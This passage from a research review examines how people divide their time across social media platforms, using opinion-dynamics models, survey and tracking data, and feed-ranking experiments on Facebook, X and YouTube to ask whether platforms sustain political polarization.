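Whether users divide their time between platforms depends on what they want. A user who wants as much as possible of one thing should spend all her time on the platform that provides the most of it. In Somazzi and colleagues' model, users want a particular mix, and the best way to get it is often to use several platforms. Real people may also use different apps for different purposes, such as one for family and another for recipes, which none of these models include. A model in which each person joins only one platform can be used to study who leaves and who stays, but not whether spending time on a second platform would change a user's opinion.

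These models are still useful for understanding whether a neutral platform can keep both camps. In Dwork and colleagues' model, each user likes posts within a certain range of opinion and dislikes the rest. A user stays only if the share of posts on the platform that they like is at least

λb / (1 + λb)

where b is how much a disliked post bothers them compared with how much they enjoy a liked one, and λ is the fraction of disliked posts that get past the platform's filter.

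Suppose half the posts on a platform come from each camp, everyone dislikes the other camp's posts, and b is 2. Without a filter, λ is 1 and people stay only if they like at least two thirds of the posts, so they start to leave. If one camp leaves faster, the other soon makes up more than two thirds of the remaining users, and only that camp stays. With a filter that removes three quarters of disliked posts, λ is 0.25 and people need to like only a third of the posts, so both camps stay. A fifth of the posts each user sees then come from the other camp.

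A homophilic algorithm might therefore give Ines more contact with the other camp than a neutral one would, if the neutral one drove that camp away. But this depends on b, because if people mind a disliked post no more than they enjoy a liked one, both camps will stay on an evenly mixed platform without any filter.

Filtering can also shrink a community. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a sports forum where better personalisation attracts fans who care about only one team. Their posts crowd out general discussion, and other users leave. Banning some users, by contrast, can leave a platform with more users and a wider range of opinion, because nobody else joins if a few people whom everyone else finds intolerable arrive first.

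Dwork and colleagues construct some populations in which a platform with nearly all the users is very vulnerable to a new rival, and others in which it can set almost any rules and still keep its users. In Sasaki and Langbort's model, the more friends people have on the dominant platform, the less they gain by following an influencer elsewhere, and the stricter that platform's rules can be without driving them away. A neutral platform that people use mainly to keep up with friends may therefore keep users from both political camps better than one they use for politics, though its users are also likely to influence each other's politics less.

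### What each model counts as success

The models measure different things, so an outcome that looks good in one can look bad in another.

| Model | What users want | What counts as success | Can opinions change? | How many platforms at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somazzi and colleagues | A set fraction of distant opinions | More satisfied users without a wider spread of opinions | Yes | Two |
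| Banisch and colleagues | Approval and diversity | A higher average reward, with both sides on the same platform | No | One in each round |
| Banchio and colleagues | Engaging content, with or without regard to harm | Users' wellbeing | Users have none | One, or two in an extension |
| Dwork and colleagues | Enough posts they like | A larger community | No | One |
| Sasaki and Langbort | Friends and news | The strictest rules that lose no users | Only beliefs about the news | One |

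The "polarization index" used by Banisch and colleagues measures audience segregation, or how far the average opinion differs from one platform to another. Opinions in their model never change, so the index can fall from its maximum to zero while the two sides disagree as much as before. Somazzi and colleagues measure the spread of opinions, which is much closer to opinion polarization.

Suppose the two camps in Ines's world end up on separate platforms and never meet. Somazzi's users with φ = 0.2 would find this as unsatisfying as a feed in which 40 percent of contacts are distant. For Banisch's users, it is the best outcome if μ is below 0.5. If μ is above 0.5, they get stuck there even though another outcome would be better for them. In Dwork's model, nobody has a reason to leave. In Banchio's model, we can't rank this outcome without knowing what the companies put in the feeds.

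## How people actually divide their attention

Ines divides one hour between two platforms, and in the fixed-share version of the two-platform model everyone else divides their time in the same proportions. Americans use about three platforms on average, but some use none, and an hour online can contain a lot of politics or hardly any. Researchers have studied how people divide their attention with surveys of which platforms they use, software that records how long they spend on news, and collections of posts that show how active users lean. None of the studies below both followed the same people across all their platforms and recorded the politics of what they saw.

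### How many platforms, and how much news

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,022 American adults between February and June 2025. PRSA's *The Most Popular Social Media Sites; a New Role for TikTok Influencers* (2026) lists the share who ever use each platform: 84 percent for YouTube, 71 for Facebook, 50 for Instagram, 37 for TikTok, 32 for WhatsApp, 26 for Reddit, 25 for Snapchat and 21 for X. On average, each adult uses about 3.5 of these platforms.

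The American National Election Studies give a lower average. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, calculated that it fell slightly, from 2.69 platforms in 2020 to 2.61 in 2024. Part of the gap between the surveys probably comes from the wording, since someone who opens Reddit once a year can truthfully say that they "ever" use it. People also came to differ more in how many platforms they use. The share who use no social media rose by about 12 percentage points among those aged 65 and over and by about 7 points among those under 30. The number of heavy users grew a little, while the number who, like Ines, use two or three platforms fell.

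People can use a platform without getting news there. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026) reports on an August 2026 survey of 5,166 adults, in which 59 percent said they got news from social media at least sometimes. Forty percent regularly got news on Facebook, 34 percent on YouTube, 23 percent on Instagram, 20 percent on TikTok, 10 percent on X and 9 percent on Reddit. The shares for all twelve sites add up to an average of about 1.6 sites per adult, or between two and three for each person who gets news from social media. So people who get news from social media usually get it from more than one site, as the models assume, but roughly four in ten adults rarely or never get news from social media.

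Somazzi and colleagues suggested that influence might be weaker on Facebook than on Twitter because people read more political news on Twitter. In Pew's survey, 57 percent of users of each platform said they regularly got news there. This gives no reason to think Facebook is less political, but the question didn't cover how much news people saw or how political it was.

News audiences on these platforms lean only moderately to one side. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to get news from Instagram, TikTok and Reddit. Republicans were slightly more likely to get it from Facebook and X. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to get it from YouTube.

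Most people don't say they want one-sided news. The Reuters Institute's *Can public demand for impartial news survive platforms and polarisation?* uses the 2026 Digital News Report survey, which covers 48 markets. Forty-five percent of respondents preferred news from sources without a particular point of view, 22 percent preferred sources that shared their view, and 15 percent preferred sources that challenged it. These answers are the closest thing to a measurement of φ, the fraction of opposing contacts that users want in Somazzi and colleagues' model. They don't measure it directly, because a preference for neutral news doesn't show how many opponents a person wants to hear from, and some people who say they want neutral news rely on openly partisan outlets.

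The 22 percent are also more likely than others to share and comment on news, to follow politics closely and to place themselves on the left or right. Someone who judged the public by its posts would therefore overestimate how many people want to hear only from their own side.

### The few who follow news everywhere

People do not always report accurately how much news they see, so some researchers record it instead. Yang and González-Bailón (2025), in *More platforms, less attention to news?*, used data from the measurement company Nielsen on about 55,000 Americans, covering 39 months between January 2016 and August 2019. A box on each television logged which programme was on, minute by minute, and software on desktop computers logged every web page and how long it stayed open. Yang and González-Bailón counted only hard news and treated YouTube separately from the rest of the web.

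About 80 percent of the panel watched news on at least one television channel. Fewer than half visited a news website, and a small fraction watched news on YouTube. About 5,300 people, roughly 10 percent, got news from all three. They were older and better educated than the rest, and most were men.

Yang and González-Bailón found that people who spent more time on news in one place generally spent more time on it elsewhere too, a pattern they call amplification. Only the link between television and YouTube wasn't statistically clear. They found no sign that time on one platform replaced time on another. Somazzi and colleagues assume the opposite in their model, which holds total activity constant, so it is a poor fit for people who add a new source without spending less time on the old one.

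The positive links make it unlikely that most people follow a fixed amount of news and only shift it between platforms. They don't prove that a new platform makes anyone follow more news. Someone who becomes interested in an election will probably watch more television, read more websites and open more videos at the same time, which would produce the same pattern.

Yang and González-Bailón didn't measure the politics of the news or of its audience, which is the biggest gap for a study of polarization. The 5,300 people might have heard both sides or the same side from several sources. The records also leave out phones, streaming, local television news, radio, podcasts and print. The missing phone data probably matters a lot, and YouTube's news audience was already growing during the study. Both may help explain why so few panelists watched news on YouTube when 34 percent of adults told Pew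 in 2026 that they regularly got news there.

### More opponents, and more allies

Survey researchers have asked about the political mix of people's networks, which the tracking data lack. Mak and Wagner (2025), in *Multi-Platform Social Media Use and Incidental Exposure*, asked Americans about their networks on several platforms and about the political content they came across without looking for it. People with politically mixed networks on several platforms reported more chance encounters with opposing views, while those with like-minded networks on several platforms reported more with views they shared. Networks on Facebook, X and YouTube mattered most.

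Mak and Wagner were surprised to find that people with like-minded networks on several platforms also reported seeing more opposing views, although a like-minded network on any single platform did not predict this. People who use many platforms may see more of everything. Alternatively, allies may share opponents' posts in order to attack them, with each extra platform bringing in a few more. Survey data can't separate these explanations. They also can't show whether networks shape exposure or whether people who are curious about politics seek out both like-minded networks and opposing views.

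People who join a second platform can see more opponents without seeing a higher proportion of them. If Ines sees ten political posts a day on one platform, nine of them from allies, and adds a second platform with the same mix, she sees two posts a day from opponents instead of one. But h, the share of the people influencing her who belong to her own camp, is still 0.9. In the two-camp version of the model, if everyone did the same without giving up any time on the first platform, allies would pull each camp outwards twice as strongly. With K and c at 3 and one contact at a time, the camps would move from about ±2.4 to about ±4.8. So survey results showing that people on several platforms meet more opposing views can be correct even though the model predicts that the extra platform strengthens the split.

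How people engage with opposing news also differs from how much of it they see. In an American panel survey, Guo and Chen (2022) found that people on several platforms came across more opposing news and thought about it more, which led them to engage more with news in general. But they engaged more with content they agreed with. A platform that ranks posts by engagement might therefore show them fewer opposing posts later, unless they also replied to posts they disagreed with.

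### The lean of a whole platform

The neutral platforms in the models can turn into echo platforms when users choose where to go. To see whether this has happened, researchers need to know how a platform's users lean. *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2024) estimated the leanings of users on nine platforms during the 2020 US election. The researchers collected 117 million links from political posts and looked up each linked outlet in Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news sources. Outlets scored −1 for a rating of extreme left, 0 for centrist and 1 for extreme right, with steps in between. As in Cinelli and colleagues' study, a user's leaning was the average score of the outlets they linked to, and only users with at least ten links to rated outlets counted.

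The researchers then measured how much users' political leanings varied on each platform. The variance was 0.19 on YouTube and 0.16 on both Facebook and Twitter, where users formed two distinct groups. It was 0.06 on Gab and Parler, and 0.04 on Scored and Reddit. Nearly all active users leaned left on Reddit and right on Gab, Parler and Scored, which are small platforms that attracted right-wing users, many of whom felt unwelcome elsewhere.

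All the Reddit data came from one forum, r/politics, so the Reddit figure shows only that the regular posters on one large political forum lean the same way. The rest of the site may be different. The YouTube links came from video descriptions, so the YouTube figure describes people who make videos, not the far larger number who watch them.

The method also counts every link as agreement with the outlet. On Voat, a now-closed site similar to Reddit, a notable share of links went to left-leaning outlets. Almost 90 percent of those links came from six forums, most of which attracted the far right or conspiracy theorists, so Di Martino and colleagues think people may have posted them mockingly. A user who linked ten times to the *New York Times* only to complain about it would score −0.33 and count as left of centre. Voat's variance of 0.10 therefore probably overstates how politically varied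 its users were.

### Twitter in 2020, X and Bluesky in 2024

The same five researchers returned to the question in 2026 in *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*. They compared the 2020 and 2024 elections on Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and Twitter, and added Truth Social and Bluesky for 2024 only. Truth Social launched in 2022 and attracts mostly Trump supporters. Bluesky resembles the old Twitter, and its active users lean strongly left.

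The first measure is the share of links that go to outlets of each leaning. On Twitter, this share fell between the elections from 16 to 10 percent for left-leaning outlets and from 48 to 34 percent for left-of-centre outlets, while it rose for right-leaning outlets. The shares on Reddit hardly changed. Facebook and YouTube both had a larger share of centrist links in 2024, although on Facebook this was mainly because the number of partisan links fell faster than the number of centrist links.

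Their second measure divides a group of outlets' share of engagement by its share of links. If right-leaning outlets supply 20 percent of a platform's links and receive 30 percent of its likes, replies and shares, the ratio is 1.5, which means links to those outlets get more engagement than average. To judge whether a ratio could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the outlets' political labels a thousand times and recalculated it each time.

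Centrist outlets received less engagement than their share of links would predict on every platform except Truth Social. Left-leaning outlets received more than expected on Reddit, as did right-leaning ones on Facebook. On Bluesky, the few links to right-leaning outlets received significantly less than expected. The researchers interpret this as attention following the majority's politics. That seems right for Bluesky, but the measure combines likes with replies and quotes. On X, left-leaning outlets received significantly more engagement than expected in 2024 even though the platform had moved right, and some of that engagement may have come from their opponents.

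The third measure is the users' average leaning, calculated as in the earlier study. On Twitter in 2020, active users who leaned left outnumbered those who leaned right. By 2024, the two groups on X were closer in size. When the researchers combined X's users in 2024 with Bluesky's, the distribution resembled Twitter's in 2020. They also compared which news outlets received the most engagement, on a scale where 1 means that engagement was divided among outlets in the same way on both platforms and 0 means that there was no overlap. Compared with their own pasts, X in 2024 scored 0.48, Facebook 0.66, Reddit 0.72 and YouTube 0.80. Bluesky scored 0.61 compared with Twitter in 2020.

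The researchers say their evidence is consistent with left-leaning users moving from Twitter to Bluesky and taking their habits with them, but that it can't establish the cause. They did not match accounts across platforms, so they didn't observe anyone moving, and they compared the combined distributions by eye. The result also depends on how many users of each platform are in the data, about 23,400 active users for X and 4,400 for Bluesky. Those numbers reflect how the researchers collected the posts as well as how many people use each site.

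On Twitter, 6,786 users posted at least ten times in both the 2020 and 2024 elections. Of those who leaned left in 2020, 96 percent still did in 2024, and 87 percent of those who leaned right still leaned right. If people's leanings had only fluctuated at random, the figures would have been about 91 and 88 percent. Few of these users changed sides, so the change in the platform as a whole probably came from people joining, leaving, or posting more or less.

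This kind of sorting changes h in different directions for different people. Suppose a platform has 60 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning users, who all hear from each other at random. If 30 of the left-leaning users leave for a new platform that only they use, their share of allies rises from 60 to 100 percent. The share falls from 60 to 43 percent for the left-leaning users who stay, and rises from 40 to 57 percent for the right-leaning users. The average over all 100 people rises from 52 to 66 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. A study of the first platform alone would find it more balanced, which is why the researchers warn that a fall in polarization on one platform can hide growing fragmentation overall.

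### People who read but do not post

The two studies of links leave out anyone who reads X every day but never shares a news link. Törnberg's surveys include such people. They use representative samples of American citizens, 7,449 interviewed after the 2020 election and 4,964 after the 2024 election, and include questions on how often people visited Facebook and Twitter and how often they posted about politics there.

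When Törnberg weighted Twitter (now X) users by how often they posted, Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 45 percentage points in 2020. By 2024, Republicans had a modest lead, a swing of about 50 points. The platform's users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic. Many Democrats therefore still visited the platform but posted far less, and a researcher who looked only at posts would have counted them as gone.

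Sorting by platform is stronger among people who post than among people who read. A left-leaning person might now post on Bluesky and read X, and the studies of links would count them only as a Bluesky user. There is also evidence of sorting among readers. The share of X's visitors who voted Republican rose, and users of smaller platforms outside the survey's main list moved about 20 points towards the Democrats. Törnberg takes this to suggest that Republicans returned to X from places such as Truth Social while Democrats moved to newer networks such as Bluesky and Threads. But the category of smaller platforms mixes many different ones, and it hadn't grown noticeably overall.

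The people who posted most about politics had the largest gap between their ratings of the two parties on the feeling thermometer. This held on Facebook and Twitter in both years, even as people in general posted less. The most active users in Baumann and colleagues' model are also at the extremes, but that model is about opinions on an issue, while Törnberg's measure is about dislike of the other party. The surveys also show how unusual these frequent posters are compared with everyone else on the platform, which the link studies can't.

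The surveys rely on people's reports of their own behaviour, and they record roughly how often people visit a platform, not how many minutes they spend there. They include questions about posting only for Facebook and Twitter, and none about what people see in their feeds. In these data, a Democrat who visits X daily to follow basketball would look the same as one who visits daily to read about immigration.

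### Time shares of real users

That last point changes how the time share ρ should be read. In the models, it is the share of a person's online time, but only political content is likely to change a political opinion. About 5 percent of the YouTube videos that Yang and González-Bailón's panel watched were news. If the same is true of Ines's forty minutes of neutral video, about two of those minutes are news. If half of her twenty minutes on the homophilic platform is political, she spends about two of her twelve political minutes on the neutral platform, or 17 percent, compared with 67 percent of her total time.

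In the two-platform model, this means giving the neutral platform a tenth of the homophilic platform's influence per minute. In the two-camp version with h at 0.9 on the homophilic platform, the split then lasts as long as everyone spends more than about 18 percent of their time there. Ines spends 33 percent. To end the split, a real neutral platform may have to take up much more of people's time than the equal-influence model suggests, unless it carries as much politics as the homophilic one.

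Television reached far more of the panel with news than any website did, so it is probably the main second source for many Americans. Its news doesn't change when one viewer's opinion does, so it works more like the constant push that Gajewski and colleagues added to one of their groups than like a second platform.

### The share of allies

If every political minute has the same influence wherever someone spends it, only the overall share of allies matters. That is h on each platform, averaged according to the time spent there. With K and c at 3 on both platforms, the split in the two-camp version lasts if the overall h is above about 0.60. With the smaller number of contacts in Somazzi and colleagues' simulations, it has to be above about 0.65. If the other platforms people use are evenly mixed, they would have to spend this much of their political time among allies:

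| Share of allies on the one-sided platform | Time needed there to sustain a split |
|---|---|
| 75% | 42–61% |
| 90% | 26–38% |
| 95% | 23–34% |

The last row might describe an echo platform such as Truth Social or Bluesky. In Pew's 2026 survey, only 2 percent of adults regularly got news from Truth Social and 1 percent from Bluesky. Even if all of these users spent a third of their political time there, the condition would hold for a few percent of the public. Echo platforms may keep their users apart from everyone else, but they are too small to explain a nationwide split.

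The larger platforms therefore matter more, and there the mix of users alone wouldn't sustain a split. On Twitter in 2020, the Democrats' 45-point lead means that Democratic voters wrote about 72 of every 100 political posts and Republican voters wrote 28, leaving out other voters. By 2024, the figures were roughly 47 and 53. If people had read posts at random, these would also have been the percentages of allies' posts that Democrats and Republicans read. Both sides would have read the same mix in each year, and a shared mix can't keep two camps apart. For h to be above 0.6 on both sides, people have to follow different accounts or the algorithm has to show them different posts.

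The models give everyone the same ρ and the same rule for choosing contacts, but in the data a politically engaged minority behaves differently from the majority. In Wojcieszak and colleagues' study, the politically engaged Twitter users followed different accounts, mostly on their own side, while most users followed no political or news accounts. The engaged minority also follows news in several places and writes most of the political posts. For the majority, politics is a small part of what they do online, and the little they see of it may come from any direction.

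If the minority meets the conditions for a lasting split and the majority doesn't, two camps could persist among the people who post while most users stay between them. Ines, who spends a third of her time on the homophilic platform, belongs to the minority.

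## What experiments on real feeds have found

The two-camp calculations assume that people's opinions follow what they see, and use the share of political content that comes from allies to work out whether a split can last. Researchers have tested that assumption by changing real users' feeds and surveying them afterwards. They usually changed the feed on one platform and left the rest of each person's media use alone. Some researchers asked about policy and others about feelings towards the parties, and results on the two often differ.

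### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiments took place around the 2020 US election. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to change the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. In most of the studies, the researchers detected no effect on attitudes. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that Michael Wagner, the collaboration's outside evaluator, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected their independence.

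Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 20,000 users of each platform for *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* and gave a random subset a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time on the platforms than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more, so the chronological feed reduced their time on the platforms by about a fifth.

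It also increased the amount of content people saw from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by more than two thirds and reduced uncivil content by almost half. Neither opinion polarization nor affective polarization changed significantly.

The feed's balance between like-minded and opposing sources hardly changed, however. Iyer reports that like-minded sources supplied 53.7 percent of the ranked Facebook feed and 48.1 percent of the chronological one, while opposing sources supplied 20.7 and 18.7 percent. Both shares were lower in the chronological feed because sources in the middle supplied more of it. Of the posts from either like-minded or opposing sources, about 72 percent came from like-minded sources in both feeds. The two-camp model's h therefore stayed about the same, so this experiment provides little evidence about what happens when people leave an echo chamber.

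*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment, which studied about 23,000 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For a random group, Facebook ranked all posts from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning lower in the feed, including posts that had nothing to do with politics. This cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third. Posts from sources with no clear leaning filled most of the space, and posts from the other side filled a smaller part. None of eight attitude measures changed, including affective polarization and how extreme people's views were.

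Another team in the same project hid all reshared posts for three months and found no significant difference in polarization. A third team paid people $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election and compared them with people who stayed off for one week. The study included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The longer break lowered affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.030 for Instagram. Neither result was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested, though the Facebook estimate had narrowly passed the usual threshold before the correction.

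### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All of these experiments took something away from people who had used a ranked feed for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, could also test the effect of introducing a ranked feed, because X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks. Payment depended on staying with the assigned feed, and 85 percent said they mostly or always did. The final sample was 4,965 people, of whom about 1,200 had been using the chronological feed and about 3,800 the ranked one.

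Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. The table shows people who started on the chronological feed.

| After seven weeks | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Held no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
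| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. Switching the algorithm off had an estimated effect of only 0.02. That group was three times as large, so a shift of 0.12 would have been easy to see. Affective polarization and party allegiance didn't change in either direction.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow while the algorithm is on. The ranked feed showed more conservative posts and fewer from news organizations, and people who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. They still follow those accounts when the algorithm is turned off. The chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

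This explains well why switching the algorithm off does so little, but it probably doesn't fully explain why switching it on has an effect. Fewer than 4% of people followed their first conservative account because of the switch, while about 7% changed their view of Zelensky. Some must have followed more accounts of a kind they already followed, and others may have responded directly to what the feed showed them. The two groups may also differ in ways no survey captured, since people on the chronological feed had made the effort to choose it. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they can't rule out a difference in personality.

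The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved, although the sample was too small to be sure of this difference. If the difference is real, the algorithm acts less like the homophily in Baumann and colleagues' model than like a constant push in one direction, which one camp follows and the other resists. The result depends on X's political leaning at the time and on what was in the news.

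### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only the position of hostile political posts, whereas switching from one feed to another changes many things at once. Their 1,256 participants used X in a web browser during the 2024 presidential campaign, with an extension that rearranged the feed as it loaded. The experiment lasted ten days, and the first three were a baseline with no changes.

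An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method. A language model scored every political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and a biased reading of political facts. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four of them. About one post in ten did so before the researchers changed anything.

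In the first experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of some of the 727 participants, which cut the number they saw by 91 percent. After a week they rated the other party 2.1 points warmer on the 100-point feeling thermometer than a control group did. In the second, it added about eleven hostile posts a day to the feeds of some of the 529 participants, and they ended up 2.5 points colder. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates run from almost nothing to more than 4 points. Democrats and Republicans responded alike. While people were scrolling, anger and sadness also fell with fewer hostile posts and rose with more, by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale, but these changes didn't show up in the survey after the experiment.

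The inserted posts came from the user's own side, so Piccardi and colleagues show that attacks by allies are enough to make people colder towards opponents. The 2023 data on Twitter's ranked feed had left this unclear. Ines could grow colder towards the other camp on a platform where she never meets any of its members, and watching an hour of cheerful neutral video wouldn't remove her own side's attacks from her feed.

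The participants were not typical users. They had to see a fair amount of politics in their feeds to qualify, and they spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X in the browser, although half spent less than 20. The experiment measured feelings and emotions, so it does not show whether anyone's policy views changed.

### News recommenders and a copy of YouTube

None of these experiments isolated the effect Pariser worried about, that of a recommender that picks news to match a person's politics. Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) built such a recommender for *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*. They collected thousands of news articles on migration, asked a separate group of people to rate them, and used the ratings to train the recommender. In the main experiments, 1,786 Germans and 1,306 Americans picked and read articles over several rounds, choosing from six suggestions each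 time. One group received articles that people with similar politics had liked, a second received an even mix of those and articles that people with different politics had liked, and a third received articles at random.

The like-minded recommender made moderates' views on migration slightly more extreme in both Germany and the United States. The published estimate was about a fifth of a standard deviation for someone at the exact centre of the left–right scale, falling to zero for people at the ends. This contrast is only suggestive, because the difference between moderates and the rest wasn't statistically significant. The like-minded recommender didn't change affective polarization. The balanced recommender had no effect on opinions. In Germany, it lowered affective polarization among moderates by about 5 points out of 100 but raised it among the most extreme participants. In the United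 States, it had no clear effect on affective polarization.

The balanced recommender didn't always lead people to read a balanced mix. With the like-minded recommender, left-leaning Germans read an average of 2.84 articles out of five that their own side had liked, compared with 2.82 with the balanced one and 1.22 with random suggestions. Selective exposure, the tendency to choose like-minded content, undid most of the balance. Only right-leaning participants read a clearly different mix with the balanced recommender than with the like-minded one.

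Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched a video and then chose the next from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. A slanted version recommended three videos from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other side, while a balanced version recommended two from each. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations grow steadily more extreme, by assigning people to video sequences that either did or did not become more extreme.

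In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for 23 minutes on average. Slanted recommendations changed which videos they chose and how long they stayed, but had hardly any effect on their policy views, feelings towards opponents or trust in the media. The first video, which the researchers picked, did affect moderates.

The two teams' results are more similar than their titles suggest. Both found small or no effects, and the people whose opinions shifted were moderates. The YouTube experiments compared only mildly different feeds, one with three allies in four and the other with two in four. The models describe a whole population seeing such feeds for a long time, which a single session can't test. Liu and colleagues say that their design can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on a small group of susceptible people. They also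 cite an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### Whether other platforms explain the null results

Somazzi and colleagues suggest that people's use of other platforms may explain the Facebook null results. If Facebook has a low K, as they suggest, a little time on a more political platform could keep opinions in place however Facebook arranges its feed. Nyhan and colleagues had already raised this possibility. According to Iyer, one of their explanations was that a large change on Facebook may be only a small change in all the information a person takes in.

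The two-camp model gives a rough idea of how small that share would have to be. In the model, a person's opinion depends on the surplus of allies over opponents. On the ranked Facebook feed, the surplus was 53.7 − 20.7 = 33 points. If like-minded content falls by a third and opposing content stays the same, the surplus drops to about 15 points. The opinion of someone influenced politically only by Facebook would then become about 54 percent milder. If Facebook supplied a third of the political influence and the other sources had the same mix as the original feed, the opinion would become 18 percent milder. If it supplied a twentieth, the change would be under 3 percent.

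With a sample of 23,000, the researchers would probably have detected the 18 percent effect and missed the 3 percent one. This assumes that three months is long enough for opinions to settle, which we can't determine from the model's time units. So the model is compatible with the null result as long as Facebook supplies only a small part of people's political influence. But if that is true, Facebook isn't keeping the camps apart, and the likely cause is the platforms or channels where people get more of their politics.

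People go to X for political news more than to most platforms, so changes to its feed should have larger effects than changes to Facebook's. Experiments partly support this prediction. On X, switching the algorithm on changed views on policy, and moving hostile posts changed feelings. But switching the algorithm off changed nothing on either platform, and the Meta experiments did not test the kinds of changes that had effects on X. The difference in results may be due to the higher K of a political platform or to the type of change.

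### Three platforms at once

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) came closest to changing a person's whole media diet. It used a browser extension to alter the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time, for up to six months from September 2024. The 9,386 participants either kept the normal ranking or received one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth added posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties, and a fifth added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

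Together, the five alternative feeds reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, as participants felt a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own. Only the feed with added news (0.044) and the one that moved constructive posts up and insults down (0.042) had significant effects individually. Support for partisan violence and empathy for the other side didn't change. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that received added news or stereotype-breaking posts.

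The six-month experiment doesn't test the argument about other platforms, because no participant had only one feed changed. Comparisons with one-platform experiments give no sign that changing three platforms multiplies the effect. A week of fewer hostile posts on X alone raised warmth towards the other party by 2.1 points, a larger change than six months on three platforms made to the gap between the parties. However, the one-week experiment removed nearly all the hostile posts from the feeds of people who saw a lot of politics, and the six-month treatments were gentler. The extension used in the six-month experiment also didn't work on phones, where most people use social media, so much of what participants saw there stayed the same.

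A better test would use two platforms and four groups, changing the feed on neither platform, only the first, only the second, or both. Suppose a person gets half of their political influence from each platform, and each change removes half of the surplus of allies there. If everybody else's views stay fixed, the effects in the model roughly add up, so one change makes the person's opinion about 25 percent milder and both make it 50 percent milder. If the group with both changes moved about twice as far as the groups with one, this would support the idea that a second platform holds opinions in place. If none of the groups moved, the explanation would fail for those two platforms, though a third platform or television could still be holding opinions in place.

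The researchers would therefore also need to record what participants see elsewhere. The Meta project partly did this by tracking which other apps people used. Iyer reports that people with the chronological feed spent 36 percent more time on TikTok and 20 percent more on YouTube. This came to 2.2 and 5.6 extra hours over the three-month study, or about five minutes a day together. The figures show that people substitute other apps, but not whether the extra videos were about politics or which side they took. Stray and colleagues measured time on all three of their platforms and found slightly less on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, with every change under half a minute a day.

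Cost is a serious obstacle. A simple comparison needs about 21,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, and four times as many to detect an effect half as large. Surveying everyone before the experiment can cut these numbers by more than half, but a four-group design would still be much larger than any experiment an independent team has managed. Like the CNN experiment, it also couldn't show whether a whole population would tip into a new state. To test that, researchers would have to change the feeds of entire communities, such as all the users in some towns, and compare them with other towns.

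### Rival explanations for the null results

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain why some found effects and others didn't.

| Experiment | Where | Length of the change | Views on issues | Feelings towards the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, chronological feed | Facebook, Instagram | 3 months | No change detected | No change detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues, fewer like-minded sources | Facebook | 3 months | No change detected | No change detected |
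| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | X | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD to the right | No change detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | X | 7 weeks | No change detected | No change detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts moved | X | 1 week | Not measured | 2.1 points warmer or 2.5 colder |
| Ludwig and colleagues, like-minded news | Test news site | One session | Moderates slightly more extreme | No change detected |
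| Liu and colleagues, slanted recommendations | Copy of YouTube | 23 minutes | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Stray and colleagues, five alternative rankings | Facebook, X, Reddit | Up to 6 months | Not reported | 1.5 points less polarized |

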